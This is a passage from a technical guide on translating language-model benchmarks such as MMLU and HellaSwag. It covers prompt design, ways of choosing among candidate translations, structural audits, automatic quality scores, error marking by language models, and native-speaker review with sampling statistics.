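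For EU20, Thellmann and colleagues joined the fields into a single text with markers between them, told DeepL to ignore the markers, and split the translation at the markers afterwards. This gives DeepL more context, but special characters can break the format. The "<" in "x < 5", for instance, may look like the start of a formatting command, so the group's later repair program encodes such characters before sending the text.

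HellaSwag is a bad fit for this method. Its answer options are often fragments of sentences, and all four have to continue the same beginning after translation. In a language with a different word order, four correctly translated sentences may no longer start with the same words, so they can't be split cleanly into a shared beginning and four endings. DeepL also returned empty translations for some of the fragments, and the researchers suspect it had trouble with incomplete sentences.

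A language model can take the whole item along with instructions. In their basic prompt, Yukhymenko and colleagues ask the model to imagine that it is translating exams for an international education centre. They supply the question and options as labelled fields and ask for the same fields back, which lets a program return them to the dataset without guessing where the options begin. They also tell the model to keep the options connected to the question and leave program code untranslated. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for government use in Dutch, uses a prompt that explains the purpose of the benchmark and contains the item as the tested model will see it. The prompt also includes an instruction not to answer the last question, because the model may otherwise solve it instead of translating it.

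The answer key can stay out of the prompt. The translator rarely needs it, and a model given the key might word the correct option more carefully than the others.

Having the whole text does not always prevent translation errors. One sentence in the *Last Translation Benchmark* reads, "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all turned the nurses into women in Czech. The contributor of each example wrote one or more rules that a correct translation must satisfy. Language models satisfied all the rules for 7.3% of the examples when the prompt omitted the rules, and for 89.8% when it included them. When the models first wrote their own rules, they did so for only 13.0%.

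Some of these rules practically contain the solution, so the jump exaggerates what a prompt can achieve. It does suggest that models can usually avoid a mistake when the prompt points it out, but seldom do so otherwise. A builder should therefore translate a few dozen items, review them with a native speaker and add the recurring mistakes to the prompt. The prompt might warn against word endings that give away the answer in WinoGrande, or list the established terms for a medical test.

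### Choosing among several translations

A language model can translate the same item several times with different results, especially at a higher "temperature", the setting that controls randomness. Yukhymenko and colleagues built a pipeline with four translation methods, three of which use this variation. The fourth and simplest, *self-check*, makes only one translation, then uses a second call in a new chat to look for errors and correct them. However, a model told to look for errors may find some that aren't there.

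In *Best-of-N*, the model generates N translations and scores each from 1 to 10, and the one with the highest score is kept. Language models are poor at numerical scoring, and the researchers found that the models sometimes favoured an early candidate even after identifying an obvious error in it. In *Universal Self-Improvement* (USI), the model merges the best features of all N candidates into one translation. This takes N + 1 calls per item, N to translate and one to merge.

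*T-RANK* has the model compare the candidates instead of scoring them. The model ranks all N candidates in each of N rounds, and their order shifts by one place each round so that every candidate appears once in every position. A final call shows the model all the candidates again and asks it to correct the winner. With five candidates, T-RANK takes 11 calls in total (2N + 1), compared with 6 for USI. Translating the 14,042 MMLU test questions into one language therefore takes about 154,000 calls instead of 84,000.

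One MMLU question in the paper, about a species with a relatively long lifespan, shows how merging translations can introduce an error. Of the three Ukrainian candidates, two correctly use "lifespan", but one uses "life cycle", which refers to stages of development. USI's merged version used "life cycle". T-RANK, given the same candidates, kept "lifespan" and also corrected a preposition. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

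The measured differences are small. The table gives xCOMET-XL scores for English-to-Ukrainian translations of WMT24++, a set of news, literary, social-media and speech texts. Each run took its candidates either from one prompt or from several differently worded prompts.

| Method | Calls per item, N = 5 | GPT-4o-mini, one prompt | GPT-4o-mini, several prompts | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
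| Single translation | 1 | 0.827 | – | 0.828 |
| Self-check | 2 | 0.821 | – | 0.826 |
| Best-of-N | 6 | 0.844 | – | 0.828 |
| USI | 6 | 0.843 | 0.849 | 0.841 (several prompts) |
| T-RANK | 11 | 0.840 | 0.845 | 0.841 (several prompts) |

Self-check made the Ukrainian slightly worse with both models. With GPT-4o-mini, best-of-N did as well as USI and T-RANK when all the candidates came from a single prompt, and worse only when they came from several. Varied prompts may therefore account for much of the advantage of USI and T-RANK. These texts are not exam questions. The researchers recommend USI for short, simple texts and T-RANK for benchmarks, the latter mainly because of the errors they saw it catch.

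T-RANK's rotation doesn't stop the judge from favouring certain positions. In the ranking of Ukrainian MMLU translations, candidates shown second had an average rank of 2.06 and those shown last averaged 3.93, where 3 would be neutral. Each candidate gets the favoured position once, so much of the bias should cancel out over the five rounds. But because the candidates rotate in a fixed order, each nearly always follows the same neighbour. The researchers noticed that a judge that finds a flaw in the first candidate tends to look for the same flaw in the rest, and the rotation does little to prevent this. Shuffling the candidates in every round would be an easy improvement.

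Independent evidence supports comparing candidates instead of scoring them. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates candidates one after another with a prompt to refine the translation. A language model then judges the candidates in pairs, as in a round-robin tournament. On the previous year's competition texts, this selection method was clearly better than scoring each candidate separately. If each pair is compared once, five candidates need ten comparisons, so the method uses about as much compute as T-RANK.

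### Whether the new translations are better

Yukhymenko and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to translate MMLU and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the result with Global-MMLU. Gemini rated the new translation better for 62% of the items in Ukrainian and Global-MMLU better for 14%. The corresponding figures were 60% and 19% in Romanian, and 53% and 25% in Lithuanian. The remaining items were draws.

Taking the judge from a different developer was a sensible precaution. Five of the six judges that Zouhar and colleagues tested ranked their own translations higher than other judges did, and Gemma 4 placed its own higher by 28% of the length of the ranking. But language models may also favour machine translation in general. All six judges scored Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations above human translations, while the human annotators preferred the human ones. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality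 Evaluation Task* (2026) describes another judge that ranked machine translations corrected by people above translations written by people from scratch. That judge may have rewarded the extra polish or penalised translators who moved further from the structure of the original.

This problem matters less here, because Global-MMLU's text in these three languages is mostly Google Translate output. Volunteers edited only a few hundred items in a typical language and none in Lithuanian. In the *Last Translation Benchmark*, all six judges agreed with the annotators that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than Google Translate. The new MMLU translations are therefore probably better than the old ones. The same majority would be much less convincing if the comparison were with a professional translation.

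The researchers also treat higher model scores as evidence of better translation. But their average gains, including 3.4 points on WinoGrande and 0.9 on MMLU, mix two kinds of comparison. In most languages the older version was a machine translation, but Bulgarian also had one made with the help of professional translators. Without the Bulgarian comparison to that version, the paper's detailed results give average gains of about 4.2 points on WinoGrande and 1.3 on MMLU.

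The models scored about 2.5 points lower on the pipeline's translation of WinoGrande than on the professional Bulgarian version, and 0.8 lower on MMLU, but 1.7 higher on HellaSwag and about 2.5 higher on ARC. The professionals may have translated the first two tests better than the pipeline did and the other two worse. But the professional WinoGrande may also give away answers through grammatical gender, and the machine-translated ARC may be easier because its wording stays close to the English. Du and colleagues found higher scores on machine translations than on professional ones in every comparison they made, yet few people would conclude that the professionals translated worse.

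The scores don't show an advantage that would justify T-RANK's extra cost either. On MMLU, the average gain was 1.2 to 1.3 points in Ukrainian and Romanian, where the researchers used T-RANK, and 1.2 to 1.6 points in Lithuanian, Turkish and Greek, where they used USI. Because the languages differ, this isn't a direct comparison of the methods.

A rise in scores is good evidence of a better translation only if it occurs on the items that the translation repaired. Suppose a new translation repairs 200 of 2,000 items and leaves the meaning of the others unchanged. If the repairs explain the rise, most of it should come from those 200. If the other 1,800 items also become easier, something else is also raising scores, such as a leaked answer or wording closer to English. To check, the benchmark's builder can give reviewers the items on which a model's result changed, along with the English original,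 the answer key and both translations in random order. The reviewers then record whether the new version corrects an error, introduces one or only changes the wording.

### Missing and misplaced parts

Even a well-translated item can be unusable if the program that assembles the benchmark loses part of it. Thellmann and colleagues audited the structure of EU20, checking that each answer key pointed to the same option number as in English, that no essential field was empty, that each item was in the right part of the dataset, and that it existed in all 20 languages. All the answer keys passed.

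Empty fields were the most visible problem. In HellaSwag's validation set, which is used for scoring, 327 of the 10,042 items (3.3%) had an empty option in at least one language. No single language had that many. The audit counted 1,039 faulty translations, or about 52 per language, so the empty options can change a language's score by at most about half a percentage point on average. But using the same intact items in every language requires repairing or dropping all 327. German also lacked 63 items entirely. MMLU had 678 faulty translations out of 280,840, and GSM8K had none.

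Other faults affected few-shot prompts, in which evaluators often put worked examples before the question. ARC has an easy part and a challenge part. In English, the worked examples come from the same part as the question, but the translated versions mixed the two parts. A model might see easy examples before a hard question in Polish and hard ones in English. For ARC, GSM8K and HellaSwag, the builders had also selected the examples separately for each language, so Polish and Danish prompts contain different ones. The audit does not measure how much this changes scores. Few-shot comparisons between languages should use the same examples in every language.

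For each language in HellaSwag, the builders mistakenly took the 99 worked examples from the validation set, which also supplies the test questions. If an evaluator draws ten of these examples at random, a question may appear among its own examples, together with its answer. The probability that a given question is one of the 99 is 99/10,042, and the probability that the draw then includes it is 10/99, so the overall probability is 10/10,042, or about 0.1%.

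The effect is largest for a model that guesses. With four options, it is right 25% of the time, so always copying leaked answers would raise its accuracy on leaked questions by 75 points. Over the whole test, this adds 0.75 × 0.1%, or about 0.08 percentage points. Thellmann and colleagues reasonably decided that this did not justify retesting all the models. For someone who evaluated only those 99 items, however, the chance of a leak would be about 10% per question and the worst-case error more than seven points.

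The group repaired the dataset by retranslating only the defective fields with DeepL. Retranslating the whole set could introduce new errors into items that were fine. The group logged every change and sent unclear cases to a person. For HellaSwag, the repair program can repeat the beginning of the text before each ending, so that DeepL receives a complete sentence.

A structural audit compares the label of the correct option, not its text, so it can miss a change in the order of the options. If a language model moves the correct answer from C to B, for example, the key remains "C" and is now wrong. Empty fields are easy to find, but duplicate options, changed numbers and answers given in place of translations need separate checks.

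### Checklist for the translation step

The steps below follow roughly the same order as the pipeline in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026). The paper develops separate prompts for each benchmark, checks the structure of the output and uses a language model to score every item. Items that score below 98 are corrected and scored again. People then review every item that still fails and 20% of the corrected items that pass.

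1. Choose a strong current language model that the benchmark will not rank. For languages with little training text, translate 50 to 100 items with a service as well, and let native speakers compare the two without knowing which is which.
2. Send the question and all its options together, in labelled fields and without the answer key. State the purpose of the test, and tell the model not to answer the question.
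3. Translate a few dozen items per language, read them with a native speaker, and add the recurring mistakes to the prompt before translating the rest.
4. If the budget allows several candidates, take them from differently worded prompts. Let the model compare them in shuffled order, and keep the losing candidates for later repairs.
5. Give every item an identifier that links it to the English original, and record the model version, the prompt and the date.
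6. Check by program that no field is empty, that the number and order of the options match the English, that no two options are identical, and that numbers, formulas and code have survived. Let a person decide about intended changes, such as converted units.
7. Confirm that every language has the same items in the same parts of the dataset, that the few-shot examples match across languages, and that no example comes from the test.
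8. Retranslate only the defective fields, log each change and run all the structural checks again.
9. Send every item that fails an automatic check to a person, along with a random sample of those that passed at the first attempt, because otherwise nobody will see the errors that the checks miss.

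## Automatic checks on translation quality

Structural checks find empty options and altered numbers, but a complete item can still be mistranslated. Builders who can't afford a native speaker for every item can check the meaning automatically by translating the item back into English, having a specially trained model score the translation, or asking a language model to mark mistranslated words.

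### Back-translation

In back-translation, a program translates the finished item back into English, and a reviewer compares the result with the original. The reviewer only needs to read English, which helps when a benchmark covers thirty languages. If the Danish text puts Tim's home 3 km from school instead of 2 miles, the back-translation will probably also say 3 km, and the reviewer will notice the change.

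Back-translation misses an error when the second translation reverses it. In a question about morals, "wrong" was translated into French as *faux*, which means "incorrect" rather than "immoral". *Faux* can easily be translated back as "wrong", which hides the error. Some errors always disappear in back-translation. In a Ukrainian item, the gender ending on a verb reveals that the answer is "bed", but the verb becomes "was" in English because English verbs have no gender.

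A good translation can also be garbled when it is translated back. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well meaning survives a round trip, acknowledges both problems but cites later studies in which round-trip quality correlated with human ratings. Earlier research reviewed in *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) found that this correlation is strong for whole translation systems but weak for single sentences. Back-translation may therefore help a benchmark builder choose between two translation programs, but it is much less reliable for finding faulty items.

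*AskQE* (2025) tested whether errors survive back-translation by planting them in translations, translating the results back, and asking GPT-4 whether each error was still identifiable. About 87% of omissions and 90% of altered meanings were, so roughly one error in ten was lost. GPT-4 was also given the correct translation and the planted error, and a reader without that help would probably find fewer.

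The losses can be much larger. Oksanen planted 5,332 errors in farm-machinery manuals in 24 languages, such as "300 hours" instead of "30 hours", or "should" instead of "must". A small open model, EuroLLM-1.7B, then translated the passages back into English, and 81% of the errors were still visible. After the model was trained on other manuals from the same manufacturer, only 65% were visible. For obligations weakened from "must" to "should" or "may", the visible share fell from 94% to 30%.

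During the same training, the model's score on COMET, a common measure of translation quality, rose from 80.0 to 84.9. The model had learned what such manuals usually say and often wrote that instead of translating the text it was given, even though the prompt explicitly told it not to correct anything. On unaltered text, it reproduced the original English word for word in 21.1% of cases, up from 1.3%.

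This is a particular worry for benchmarks, because many language models have probably seen the English MMLU and GSM8K in training. A model that recognises a question may restore the English from memory, in which case a flawless back-translation is not evidence that the Polish version is good. The size of this effect on exam questions is unknown. Oksanen used a small model and manuals, which are far more repetitive than exams.

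A model can also compare the English with the translation, without translating back. Before it was trained for this task, EuroLLM flagged 19% of the planted errors and 18.5% of the unaltered passages, so it was useless as a check. After training on examples with planted errors, it flagged 91% of the errors and 3.4% of the unaltered passages. But when Oksanen checked its alerts on real Finnish translations, most were false, which suggests that planted errors are easier to recognise than natural ones.

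### Quality-estimation scores

*Quality estimation* means scoring a translation against its source text, without a human reference translation. Two widely used families of scoring models are CometKiwi, which never uses a reference, and xCOMET, which can use one when available. In both, a neural network converts the two texts into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and further layers turn these into a single score.

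The developers train the whole network on translations that people have rated, adjusting it until its scores come close to the human ratings. Many of these ratings follow MQM, a scheme in which annotators mark each error and deduct points for it, for example 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one. The score therefore predicts how a person would rate the translation. The network's input doesn't include the answer key, so the score can't show whether an error changes the correct answer.

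In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann and colleagues scored all of EU20 from 0 to 1 with xCOMET-XXL, the largest version of xCOMET. They also used three language models to mark errors in every item. The table shows ranges across the 20 languages, and its last column gives the share of items in which at least two of the three models marked no errors.

| Test | Median length in words | Median score | Correlation of length with score | Items judged clean |
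|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 27–44 | .97–.98 | −.25 to −.43 | 72.6% |
| MMLU | 38–59 | .83–.94 | −.39 to −.68 | 66.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 58–88 | .79–.92 | −.29 to −.47 | 65.2% |
| GSM8K | 73–99 | .80–.90 | −.39 to −.68 | 56.7% |
| HellaSwag | 112–183 | .42–.65 | Often below −.60 | 19.3% |

The Spearman correlation between item length and score reaches −.75 in German HellaSwag. This measure compares two rankings, and would be −1 if every longer item scored lower than every shorter one. Some of this is expected because a longer text has more room for error. But a builder who reads the lowest-scoring items first will mostly read the longest ones.

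HellaSwag's low scores may also be due to its wrong answers, which are deliberately odd and stay odd in a faithful translation. Thellmann and colleagues left HellaSwag out of a later analysis because these endings would look like faults in the English. A scoring model and the three language models could all mistake this oddness for poor translation, so their agreement doesn't show how bad the translations are. Some translations are certainly bad, such as those with empty options.

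These differences make a single cut-off unworkable. Discarding every item that scores below .70 would remove at least half of HellaSwag in every language, since its highest median is .65, but keep at least half of every other test. Much of the discarded text may be long or deliberately odd but correctly translated, while a short ARC item with stopping distance mistranslated as stopping time could easily pass.

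Scores aren't comparable across languages either. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested this using 102 English sentences with good translations into nine languages. GPT-4o inserted serious errors into the translations, and native speakers checked them. Combining these errors produced translations with one to five errors in each language. If a model's scores were comparable across languages, translations with the same number of errors would get about the same score.

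Translations with the same number of errors got different scores depending on the language. xCOMET-XL, a smaller version of xCOMET that here also used a reference translation, gave German translations with one error an average of 91 out of 100 and Lao translations with one error 64. German translations with four errors averaged 66, still higher than Lao translations with one. A benchmark builder who applied the same cut-off to both languages would keep bad German items and discard much better Lao ones.

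The 2023 version of CometKiwi scores some languages lower than others, and the differences don't simply follow the amount of training text. For translations with one error, it gave German and Lao both about 61, but gave Sinhala, which like Lao has little training text, 74. The 2022 version scored all nine languages between 74 and 80. A benchmark builder therefore can't guess which languages a model will favour, or assume that a newer version is less biased.

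*XQ-MEval* proposes to correct the scores with the formula

z = (score − μ) / σ

where μ is the average score for a language and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely its scores vary. This slightly improved the match between scores and error counts. For xCOMET in all nine languages, the rank correlation over single translations rose from .44 to .49.

Whether the formula makes scores comparable across languages depends on which translations μ and σ come from. The researchers calculated them from translations with the same range of errors in every language. If a builder calculated them from the benchmark itself, every language would average 0, and a language with worse translations would look as good as the rest. The scores could still rank items within a language, but they couldn't show which language needs the most work.

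### Error spans marked by language models

A reviewer can't locate errors from a score alone. In *error-span annotation*, a person or a model marks the exact words that are wrong and gives each error a type and a severity. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors*, by Thellmann and colleagues, tested how well models do this on real benchmark translations, using 25 EU20 items in each of nine languages, 225 in total. One professional translator or linguist per language marked every error, classed it as major or minor, and wrote a corrected translation. Four language models and xCOMET-XXL then marked errors in the same items.

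To compare the two sets of marks, the researchers paired each of the model's marks with at most one of the professional's. Two marks could form a pair if they shared at least 80% of the length of the shorter one. In one German example, marks of 60 and 40 characters matched because they had 34 characters in common, which is 85% of the shorter mark.

*Precision* is then the share of the model's marks that have a partner, and *recall* is the share of the professional's marks that have one. *Span F1* combines the two:

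F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the professional marks six errors and the model marks three, two of which match, precision is 2/3, recall is 1/3 and F1 is .44. The table gives the averages over the nine languages. Its last column gives the F1 for judging whether an item contains any error.

| Annotator | Span F1 | Recall | Marks per item | Median characters per mark | Any-error F1 |
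|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | – | – | 6.1 | 10 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | .55 | .44 | 3.2 | 19 | .95 |
| xCOMET-XXL | .28 | .32 | 7.0 | 8 | .88 |
| Mistral Large | .23 | .17 | 2.7 | 21 | .88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .15 | .09 | 1.4 | 20 | .77 |
| Llama 4 | .13 | .08 | 1.3 | 23 | .63 |

Some of the disagreement is only about where an error starts and ends. A typical GPT-5.2 mark is about twice as long as a professional's, so it may cover two errors that the professional marked separately. The mark can be matched to only one of them, and the other counts as missed. Such differences can lower scores considerably when the matching is strict. In a separate test with a single known error per sentence, Mistral Large's F1 for errors of meaning was .34 when its marks had to match exactly and .60 when they could extend up to three tokens (words or parts of words) too far on either side.

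Boundaries can't explain the lowest scores on EU20, however. GPT-4o-mini made 1.4 marks per item, while the professionals made about six. Even if all its marks had been right, its recall would have been about 23%. The weaker models left most of the errors unmarked. The "judged clean" percentages in the EU20 profile come from the same three models, so they are probably too high.

The high any-error scores are weak evidence that the programs can detect errors, because a program that flagged every item would also do well. Items have six marks on average, so most probably contain at least one error. If 80% of them did, flagging everything would score .89, about the same as xCOMET-XXL and Mistral Large. The five automatic annotators barely agreed on which items had errors, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .037, where 0 is chance.

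Models also mistake oddities inherited from the English for translation errors. Llama 4 did so in about 13% of its marks, almost as often as Mistral Large. GPT-5.2 did so in 6%, slightly less often than the professionals, but this figure may be too low because GPT-5.2 also decided which English passages were odd. A builder can reduce these mistakes by having a model check the English items first. If a mark in the translation matches a flagged English passage, the reviewer can decide about both versions together.

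It is hard to judge whether .55 is good, because the study used only one professional per language and so couldn't measure how far two would have agreed. GPT-5.2's score ranged from .34 in French to .78 in Slovenian, which could reflect the habits of the two professionals as much as the model's command of the languages.

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison for one language pair, English–Russian. Three professional linguists independently marked errors in 600 translations. The researchers then scored one linguist and everyone else against the other two linguists. Their matching rule differs from that of Thellmann's group, so the numbers in the two studies are only roughly comparable.

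| Annotator, English–Russian | Span F1 |
|---|---|
| Three language models combined | .521 |
| GPT-5.4 | .487 |
| Third professional | .455 |
| Trained non-experts, two translations side by side | .428 |
| Trained non-experts, one translation at a time | .377 |
| xCOMET-XXL | .243 |
| Annotators from the WMT translation competition | .206 |

Professionals matched each other at only .455, so a score of .55 on EU20 may be about as high as can be expected. GPT-5.4 outperformed the non-experts, who were native Russian speakers with advanced English but no training in translation, much like the people many benchmark builders recruit. It also found 75% of the errors that the professionals considered serious, while the third professional found 65%.

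The third professional was still better than the combined system at picking the better of two translations, choosing correctly 75.3% of the time compared with 69.3%. More than half of GPT-5.4's marks matched no professional's mark, though the same was true of the third professional's marks. Automatically rewriting every marked passage would therefore change a lot of text that a professional would have left alone.

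The results also depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of .27 with an older standard prompt and about .46 with short instructions and two examples annotated jointly by several professionals. Carelessly annotated examples gave worse results than no examples. The same short prompt worked about as well as a second human annotator from English into German, but from English into Italian only about 12% of GPT-5.4's marks matched those of the human annotators. Popov and colleagues attribute the low precision to the Italian annotators, who marked far fewer errors. None of the language pairs includes a language with little training text.

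### Ordering items for human review

These checks can help choose which items a person should read first, though none of them can establish whether an item is acceptable. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tested this on English translations of Buddhist scriptures in Pali. Three strong language models scored each translation from 0 to 100, with only the Pali text for comparison. Reading the 300 worst-scoring translations out of 3,000 would have caught 169 of the 207 major errors (81.6%), compared with about 21 for a random 300.

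The figure is somewhat inflated because the same three models had also decided which translations contained major errors, although they had a human translation to consult for that task. Metzger then labelled 500 translations by hand, and the models' scores were still the best signal tested. Back-translation added little. Scores from models no stronger than the translators were useful but clearly worse, and a public version of CometKiwi ranked the translations almost at random. Pali is an extreme case, but benchmark builders in other languages with few rated translations should test a scoring model on known errors before relying on it.

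For a translated benchmark, a strong language model that marks errors is the best basis for the ordering, and it is cheap enough to run on every item. Popov and colleagues estimate that checking 10,000 translations would cost about $85 with GPT-5.4 and almost $49,000 with one professional. The marks can also guide repair, as in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, where the judge marks the faulty words and scores each item.

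Builders should rank items for review separately for each test and language, so that HellaSwag doesn't take up all the reviewers' time and a language isn't left out because its scores are generally high. *XQ-MEval* found that scores from prompted language models also vary between languages. If scores depend mostly on length, builders can also compare items only with others of similar length.

Some errors will always end up at the bottom of the list. Metzger's first, simpler ranking used the rarity of the Pali wording and the differences between translations. In the fifth of translations it ranked safest, 1.8% had a major error and another 8.2% a minor one. A random sample from the bottom of the list gives an estimate of how many errors the ranking misses, but the sample has to be fairly large. If 1.8% of the items have a major error, a sample of 100 has about a 16% chance of containing none.

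## Asking native speakers whether a translation is acceptable

Automatic checks can suggest which translations to read first, but a speaker of the language still has to decide whether they are good enough to use. The pass rate depends partly on the review's design. In one published review, 90% of the Mandarin translations were acceptable, or 99% if a middling rating counted as a pass.

### What to ask

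A builder can ask whether a translation means the same as the English, whether it reads naturally, or whether the question still has the same correct answer. A translation can pass on one count and fail on another:

| Translation | Same meaning? | Natural wording? | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian shop hires goblins instead of elves | No | Yes | Yes |
| Danish Tim lives 3 km from school instead of 2 miles | No | Yes | No |
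| Ukrainian girl "having passed across the crossbar" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ukrainian verb ending that gives away "bed" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A reviewer who considers only meaning will reject a mistranslation that does no harm in an arithmetic test and accept a translation that is accurate but clumsy. In fill-in-the-blank items, a verb ending can give away an option or rule one out even when the translation is otherwise acceptable, so reviewers should also look for wording that does this.

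In *FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, 2026), three native speakers per language answered every question and judged whether the sentences were natural. An entry stayed in the test if at least two of them answered correctly and at least two found the wording acceptable. The benchmark tests whether a model can distinguish two uses of the same verb, as in leaving a bank after a chat and leaving a bank at the age of sixty. A language model generated the English and Japanese items separately, so they aren't translations of each other, but the same review would work for translated items.

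Of 731 English entries, 599 passed the checks for both a clear answer and natural wording. Another 89 had a clear answer but unnatural wording, and 34 read naturally but at least two of the three annotators got the answer wrong. In Japanese, 49 of 549 entries failed, but 43 of those read naturally, so checking only for naturalness would have kept them.

Reviewers can reliably answer the questions themselves only when no specialist knowledge is needed. On a law or physics question, they may be wrong for reasons unrelated to the translation. *BenchMAX* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a suite of ten tasks in 17 languages, required annotators to hold at least a bachelor's degree because some of the material was specialised. Even a graduate can't solve every science question, so for hard items it is more realistic to show reviewers the answer key and ask whether the same option is still correct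 in the translation.

The instructions also have to define "natural". Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, built a safety test from Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and translated it into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. In workshops, language professionals chose the best of several models' translations for each of 20 examples, or wrote their own. They kept nine of the models' translations in Chinese and nine in Tamil, but only two in Malay. The Malay group had respelled many words informally to preserve the tone of the Singlish. If their instructions had mentioned only meaning, they would have had no reason to change the standard spelling.

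### What the reviewer sees

Reviewers need the English to notice that 2 miles has become 3 km. But the English also helps them understand a clumsy translation, so they may overlook wording that would puzzle a reader who sees only the translation. A builder can avoid this by showing the item in stages:

1. The reviewer sees the question and options in the target language, answers if possible, and marks anything unclear or unnatural.
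2. The reviewer sees the English and marks differences in meaning.
3. The reviewer sees the answer key and decides whether the same option is still correct, and whether the wording points towards or away from it.

The software should save each response before it shows the next stage. Otherwise reviewers may remove a complaint once the English has made the sentence clear.

### Whether the answer survives translation

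In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) checked directly whether translation had changed the answers. They built a test for programs that detect harmful content in chatbot conversations, so the main answer to each item is "harmful" or "safe". For 50 items in each of 16 languages, three people labelled the English text and its translation, and rated the quality of the translation.

The annotators often disagreed about what was harmful. The paper reports a Krippendorff's alpha of .46, although its figures for the individual languages average only about .41. Yet when the researchers compared the majority label for each English text with the majority label for its translation, alpha was .94.

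These figures measure different things. Suppose three people read a joke about poisoning a neighbour's dog. Two label the English version harmful and one labels it safe, and each gives the Polish version the same label. Their disagreement lowers the first figure, but the second shows perfect agreement because the majority label is "harmful" in both languages. People differ in how much they tolerate, but these differences have little effect on the second figure because each person applies the same standard to both versions.

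The .94 is therefore good evidence that the translations rarely turned a harmful text into a safe one or the reverse. It is probably somewhat too high, since people who have just labelled the English may repeat the label for the translation. Giving the English to one group of bilingual annotators and the translations to another would prevent this, but the groups would need to have more than three people each, because differences in tolerance would no longer cancel out.

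Japanese had the lowest figure, .76. If about half the items are harmful, that means the majority label changed for about six of the 50 Japanese items. In ten of the 16 languages, it changed for at most one item.

### Choosing a scale

For *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, native speakers of Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu rated translations of children's questions against the English on a three-point scale. A 2 meant the translation kept the meaning, sounded natural and used words a child could understand. A 1 meant it had small problems that left the meaning intact, and a 0 meant it changed the meaning or was unnatural.

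*FrameBench* asked Japanese annotators for a yes or no, but had English annotators choose between "unacceptable", "acceptable" and "natural". The researchers hoped the three options would keep the English annotators' standards from drifting as they worked. Only "natural" counted as a pass. The table shows how much pass rates depend on such rules.

| Texts | Only the top rating passes | The middle rating passes too |
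|---|---|---|
| Child safety, Hindi | 98% | 100% |
| Child safety, Urdu | 98% | 100% |
| Child safety, Mandarin | 90% | 99% |
| *FrameBench*, English | about 86% | about 99% |

The Japanese annotators accepted about 98% of the *FrameBench* texts. The English texts therefore look 12 points worse than the Japanese under the rule Yano and Sasano chose, and slightly better under the lenient one. The Japanese figure is also high partly because one of the researchers rewrote unnatural sentences and the annotators judged the revised versions.

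Yano and Sasano chose the strict rule partly because "unacceptable" was so rare in their data that the lenient rule would have put almost every item in the same group. That is a reasonable way to choose a rule for filtering items, but a builder who reports an acceptance rate should choose the rule before the review starts, to avoid the temptation to pick whichever gives the better number.

Another weakness of the child-safety scale is that it combines several questions into one rating. A translation can get a 0 because its meaning changed or only because its wording is unnatural, and it can get a 1 for awkward grammar or for a word too hard for a seven-year-old. A builder who gets nine 1s and one 0, as happened in Mandarin, can't tell from the ratings what to fix. Separate yes/no answers for meaning and wording would take the reviewer only a few seconds longer.

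Longer scales give averages, which are easy to misread as acceptance rates. Kumar and colleagues used a slider from 0 to 100 with seven labelled marks, and the translations averaged 81.15. That average doesn't show how many translations were acceptable, because it would be about the same if every translation scored 81 or if 81% scored 100 and the rest scored 0. Long scales are more useful for comparing two translations of the same text, where small differences matter, but a short scale with a written definition of each level is better for deciding whether to keep an item.

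### Drawing the sample

The child-safety reviewers each read 100 of the 500 prompts, drawn at random. A 95% confidence interval shows how far the rate in such a sample may be from the rate in the whole set. For rates near 100%, the Wilson interval is a good choice because it never goes above 100%. If p is the acceptance rate in the sample, n is the number of items in it and z is 1.96, the interval is

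(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 93.0% to 99.4% for Hindi and Urdu, which each had 98 top ratings out of 100, and 82.6% to 94.5% for Mandarin, which had 90. The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole set. Here it is a fifth, so the true intervals are about a tenth narrower.

Other sample sizes give wider or narrower intervals:

| Items reviewed | 95% interval if 90% pass |
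|---|---|
| 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% |
| 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% |
| 400 | 86.7% to 92.6% |

Fifty items per language are enough to detect a very poor translation but not to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. Halving the width of the confidence interval for the acceptance rate takes about four times as many items.

The sample also has to come from the material the builder wants to describe. Kumar and colleagues balanced theirs between their test and the data used to train a safety classifier. Two fairly small open models translated the training data, while GPT-4o translated the test, then critiqued and revised its own draft. The average of 81.15 covers both sets, and the test translations alone may well be better.

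Random sampling works less well when items share most of their text. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They translated 460 English scenarios into 107 languages with Google Translate. The scenarios follow a template and contain only 61 different English words, so if Google Translate gets "stroller" wrong, the same error will probably appear in most scenarios that include one. Checking fifty random scenarios therefore gives much less information than fifty independent checks would. It would be better for the reviewer to check the template, and then a few scenarios for each of the 18 types of character.

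Jin and colleagues had crowd workers rate the translations in 44 of the 107 languages. The other 63 are unlikely to be a random selection, because crowd workers are easiest to find for widely used languages, which translation programs also usually handle best. Good ratings in the 44 therefore don't show that the translations in the other 63 are acceptable.

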